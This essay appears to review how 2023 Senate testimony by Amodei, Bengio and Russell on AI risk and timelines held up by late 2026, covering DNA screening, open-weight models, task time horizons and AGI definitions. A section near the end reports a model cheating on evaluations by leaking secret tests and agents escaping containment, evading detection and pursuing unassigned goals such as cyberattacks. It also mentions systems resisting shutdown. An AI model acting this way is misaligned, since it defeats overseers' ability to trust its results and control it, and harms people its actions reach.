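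A bill to do much of this already existed. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced it in February, and Klobuchar had questioned the three witnesses in 2023. The bill would make sellers check their customers as well as their orders. It was still moving slowly through Congress when Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on the letter in June.

Screening would not have affected the Indian plot, because extracting ricin from castor beans requires no synthetic DNA. It also relies mostly on comparing orders with known threats, so it could miss a harmful protein that AI had designed to look unfamiliar. According to mattsbiodefense, this is possible in theory, but current models are probably not good enough. For now, compulsory screening would probably be most effective against someone trying to copy a known virus, which is also the kind of attack AI seems most likely to help with.

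### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot enforce its safeguards on people who use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Amodei told the senators that a company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, change what it will do, and cut off a user. Once the company has published the weights, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Users can retrain their own copies to stop refusing requests, and they have no account for the company to ban. OpenAI passed alarming messages to the police in Brazil, but a company would not see such messages from people running their own copies of its model.

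Amodei thought that the open models of 2023 carried fairly limited risks and that smaller ones did more good than harm, but he worried about what would happen as the models grew. Bengio wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous and have them carefully evaluated before release. Russell suggested making publishers liable, and compared them to a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to use too much in one place.

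Open-weight models have since stayed close behind the leading models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, all Chinese, were still only some months behind. If the same lag holds for biology, by early 2027 an open-weight model could be as helpful with a known weapon as Anthropic judged its own model to be in September 2026. General test scores may be a poor guide to a model's ability in biology, and developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Still, the companies' safeguards may delay the danger by only a few months, and an American law could not retrieve a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

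### Does Amodei gain from the warning?

Hawley asked at the hearing who would profit from AI, and got Amodei to confirm that Google had a stake of roughly 10% or more in Anthropic. A warning that AI could soon help build weapons also makes the product sound powerful. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and limits on open-weight models would hurt competitors that give their models away. The June 2026 letter asked Congress to put new duties on DNA suppliers, not on the AI companies whose chiefs signed it. Two months earlier, mattsbiodefense had reported that OpenAI was backing a bill to protect AI firms from lawsuits over harm their models cause.

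These are good reasons to want outside evidence, but they don't make the warning false. Bengio and Russell, both academics, asked for rules at least as strict as Amodei's. Amodei wanted government experts and other outsiders to test Anthropic's models and have the power to keep them off the market. Some DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience, signed the letter even though they would have to do the screening. But a legal requirement would also stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

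A general warning about AI may help a company sell it, but evidence that the company's own chatbot helps attackers can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. This may be why the developers played down the scientists' transcripts in the spring, while their industry's leaders warned Congress about much the same danger in June. A company's admission that criminals have misused its model therefore deserves more trust than its chief executive's forecast.

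## Is human-level AI arriving on Bengio's shorter timetable, and was Russell right about language models?

Bengio's shorter timetable for human-level AI, five years, runs until July 2028, which was about twenty months away in early December 2026. He defined human-level AI by comparison with humans on "most cognitive tasks", but didn't specify which humans or how to count tasks.

### How long a task can AI finish?

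The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to AI systems and to skilled people, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the people take. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A 27-hour horizon means that the AI has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person about 27 hours, though the AI's own working time may be different.

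In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued until July 2028, the longest horizon would be about 1,300 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work.

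The growth rate of METR's time horizons is easier to trust than their exact level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, tested different ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

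Doublings may not represent equal amounts of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The same models at work

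Real work is often messier than METR's tasks, and AI does worse at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff presumably choose tasks that seem suited to agents, so the success rate on all research tasks could be lower.

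Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He looked at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, a stricter test than METR's usual 50%. His figures imply a length of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI, while extrapolating from the same models' benchmark scores gives one 33 times as long. Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

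AI is also weak at some kinds of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Faster progress in other areas has apparently not carried over to this task.

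### Does this count as "most cognitive tasks"?

The answer could already be yes if the comparison is with an ordinary adult. Most adults can't write a complex program or do university mathematics, and current models can do both. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Bengio specified "most" cognitive tasks, so a few weaknesses wouldn't disqualify a system.

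But proving a theorem, however difficult, is one task, while most jobs also require people to remember what happened last month, notice when their instructions are wrong and decide what is worth doing next. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though the tasks were in a field their makers understand unusually well. AI that needs a person to check its work and choose its projects isn't yet comparable to a good employee.

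The stricter reading is probably closer to what Bengio meant, because he was worried about systems that could act in the world and escape human control. By that standard, human-level AI had not arrived by December 2026. It could still arrive by July 2028, since the success rate on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months.

### Bengio's estimates since 2023

Bengio's August 2023 estimate left little room for human-level AI within five years. Progress since then makes those odds look too low.

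In October 2025 Bengio co-wrote a paper that proposed a more precise standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029, slightly after Bengio's five-year mark. But two scores are too few to establish a trend, and the remaining abilities may be harder to achieve. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

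By autumn 2026 Bengio was warning about systems that already existed. He said in September that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those for nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He gave a similar warning in November in CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

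Bengio's 2023 testimony that a breakthrough in reasoning could be close has held up well. He also reported that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known. Fourteen months after the hearing, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Both men deserve some credit, because reasoning improved greatly and o1 combined language models with reinforcement learning, a technique that already existed.

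### Russell's reasons for doubt

Russell argued that language models were not general-purpose AI, partly because they had no memory beyond their context window, the text a model can consider at once. In 2023, ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words. Windows are now far larger, and agents can save notes to files and read them later. But using a model still doesn't normally change its trained parameters, so it doesn't learn from a month on the job as a person would. Russell was right about the limitation, but engineers have found ways to work around much of it.

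He also wrote that language models could not deliberate for long, because they process their input through a fixed number of circuit layers before producing output. But a model can deliberate for longer by writing out its working before it answers, because it runs through all its layers again for each word and can use what it has already written. If a model with 100 layers answers with a single word, the calculation behind that word can have only about 100 successive stages. If it first writes 1,000 words of working, the calculation can have up to about 100,000.

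Researchers already knew in 2022 that asking a model to work step by step improved its answers, so Russell somewhat overstated the problem even at the time. Reasoning models went further because developers used reinforcement learning to reward them for reaching correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of AI progress around the time these models appeared in 2024. It cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may have benefited less.

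Russell's complaint about arithmetic has held up worst. He wrote that models still could not do multi-digit addition correctly, despite millions of examples and hundreds of explanations in their training data. Current models can do it by writing out the working or running a short program. His larger concern was whether AI can generalise from examples, and the Riemann proof suggests that it can sometimes do much more than repeat them.

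Planning has improved a lot, but it is harder to judge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) suggests that most very long projects are collections of shorter tasks. If so, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any length by dividing it among copies of itself. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

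OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Russell's last example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away. He wrote that there was "not even the beginning of an idea" of how language models could do something similar. AI has done nothing comparable by itself, since LIGO required physical theory, precise engineering and decades of building and testing. But LIGO also took more than a thousand people, so it is a better test of whether AI could replace a scientific community than of whether AI could match a single scientist. Companies now have at least the beginning of an idea, which is to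 automate research one task at a time.

### Was more data and computing power enough?

Nobody has properly tested Russell's main claim, that scale alone was unlikely to produce AGI, because companies added new training methods and tools while also adding computing power. If AGI arrives in 2028, Russell could fairly say that scale didn't produce it alone. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that won't prove him right, since the companies may not have scaled far enough.

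It is less clear whether the additions were the conceptual breakthroughs Russell thought were missing. He listed three: a design that necessarily produces a consistent internal model of the world, a truly cumulative way of learning and discovering, and the ability to plan and manage activity over long periods. Reinforcement learning was not new. In his testimony, Russell traced it to a draughts program shown on television in 1956 and mentioned that Google hoped to combine it with language models. AI has become much better at long tasks by using familiar ideas on an enormous scale, which counts somewhat against his view. There has been no obvious breakthrough in consistent world models or cumulative learning, and he would probably say that the remaining weaknesses are what he expected.

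In March 2025 Russell told *New Scientist* that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued, and that this had started to become obvious about a year earlier. That month the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The longest time horizon METR had measured was then about an hour. Time horizons have risen since, but this doesn't refute Russell's remark, because reinforcement learning drove much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Still, anyone who concluded from it that AI progress was about to stall would have been badly wrong.

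### Amodei on science and autonomy

Amodei also expected AI to produce extraordinary insights across many fields of science within two to three years. One clear success came on 20 May 2026, two months before that window closed, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the 80-year-old unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The Riemann proof was an even greater achievement, but it came four months too late.

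Both results are in mathematics, where researchers can check a proof without running an experiment. They don't show that AI was producing extraordinary insights across science by July 2026. Amodei was right about how impressive the results could be, but he probably expected similar results in other fields sooner.

His forecast about autonomous AI had no end date, but there were signs of trouble by June 2026. That month METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR noted that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

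More serious incidents followed outside such tests. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post of 11 September 2026, Bengio described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. Others had coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. He noted that some of these actions would be crimes if a person took them.

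In his 2023 testimony, Bengio compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract, which the other party can follow to the letter while defeating its purpose. Cheating on a test fits that description closely. He also warned that loss of control might be only a few years away, with a system resisting being switched off so that it could reach its goal. Escaping containment and evading detection are steps in that direction, so his warning looks well timed, even though people have kept control so far.

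### How other forecasters did

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

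Some forecasters now expect much faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A few months earlier, the group's most bullish member had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

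They changed their minds largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, a system could be superhuman at AI research and still be worse than people at many other cognitive tasks.

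Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so in March she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first guess, although METR had switched to harder tasks by then.
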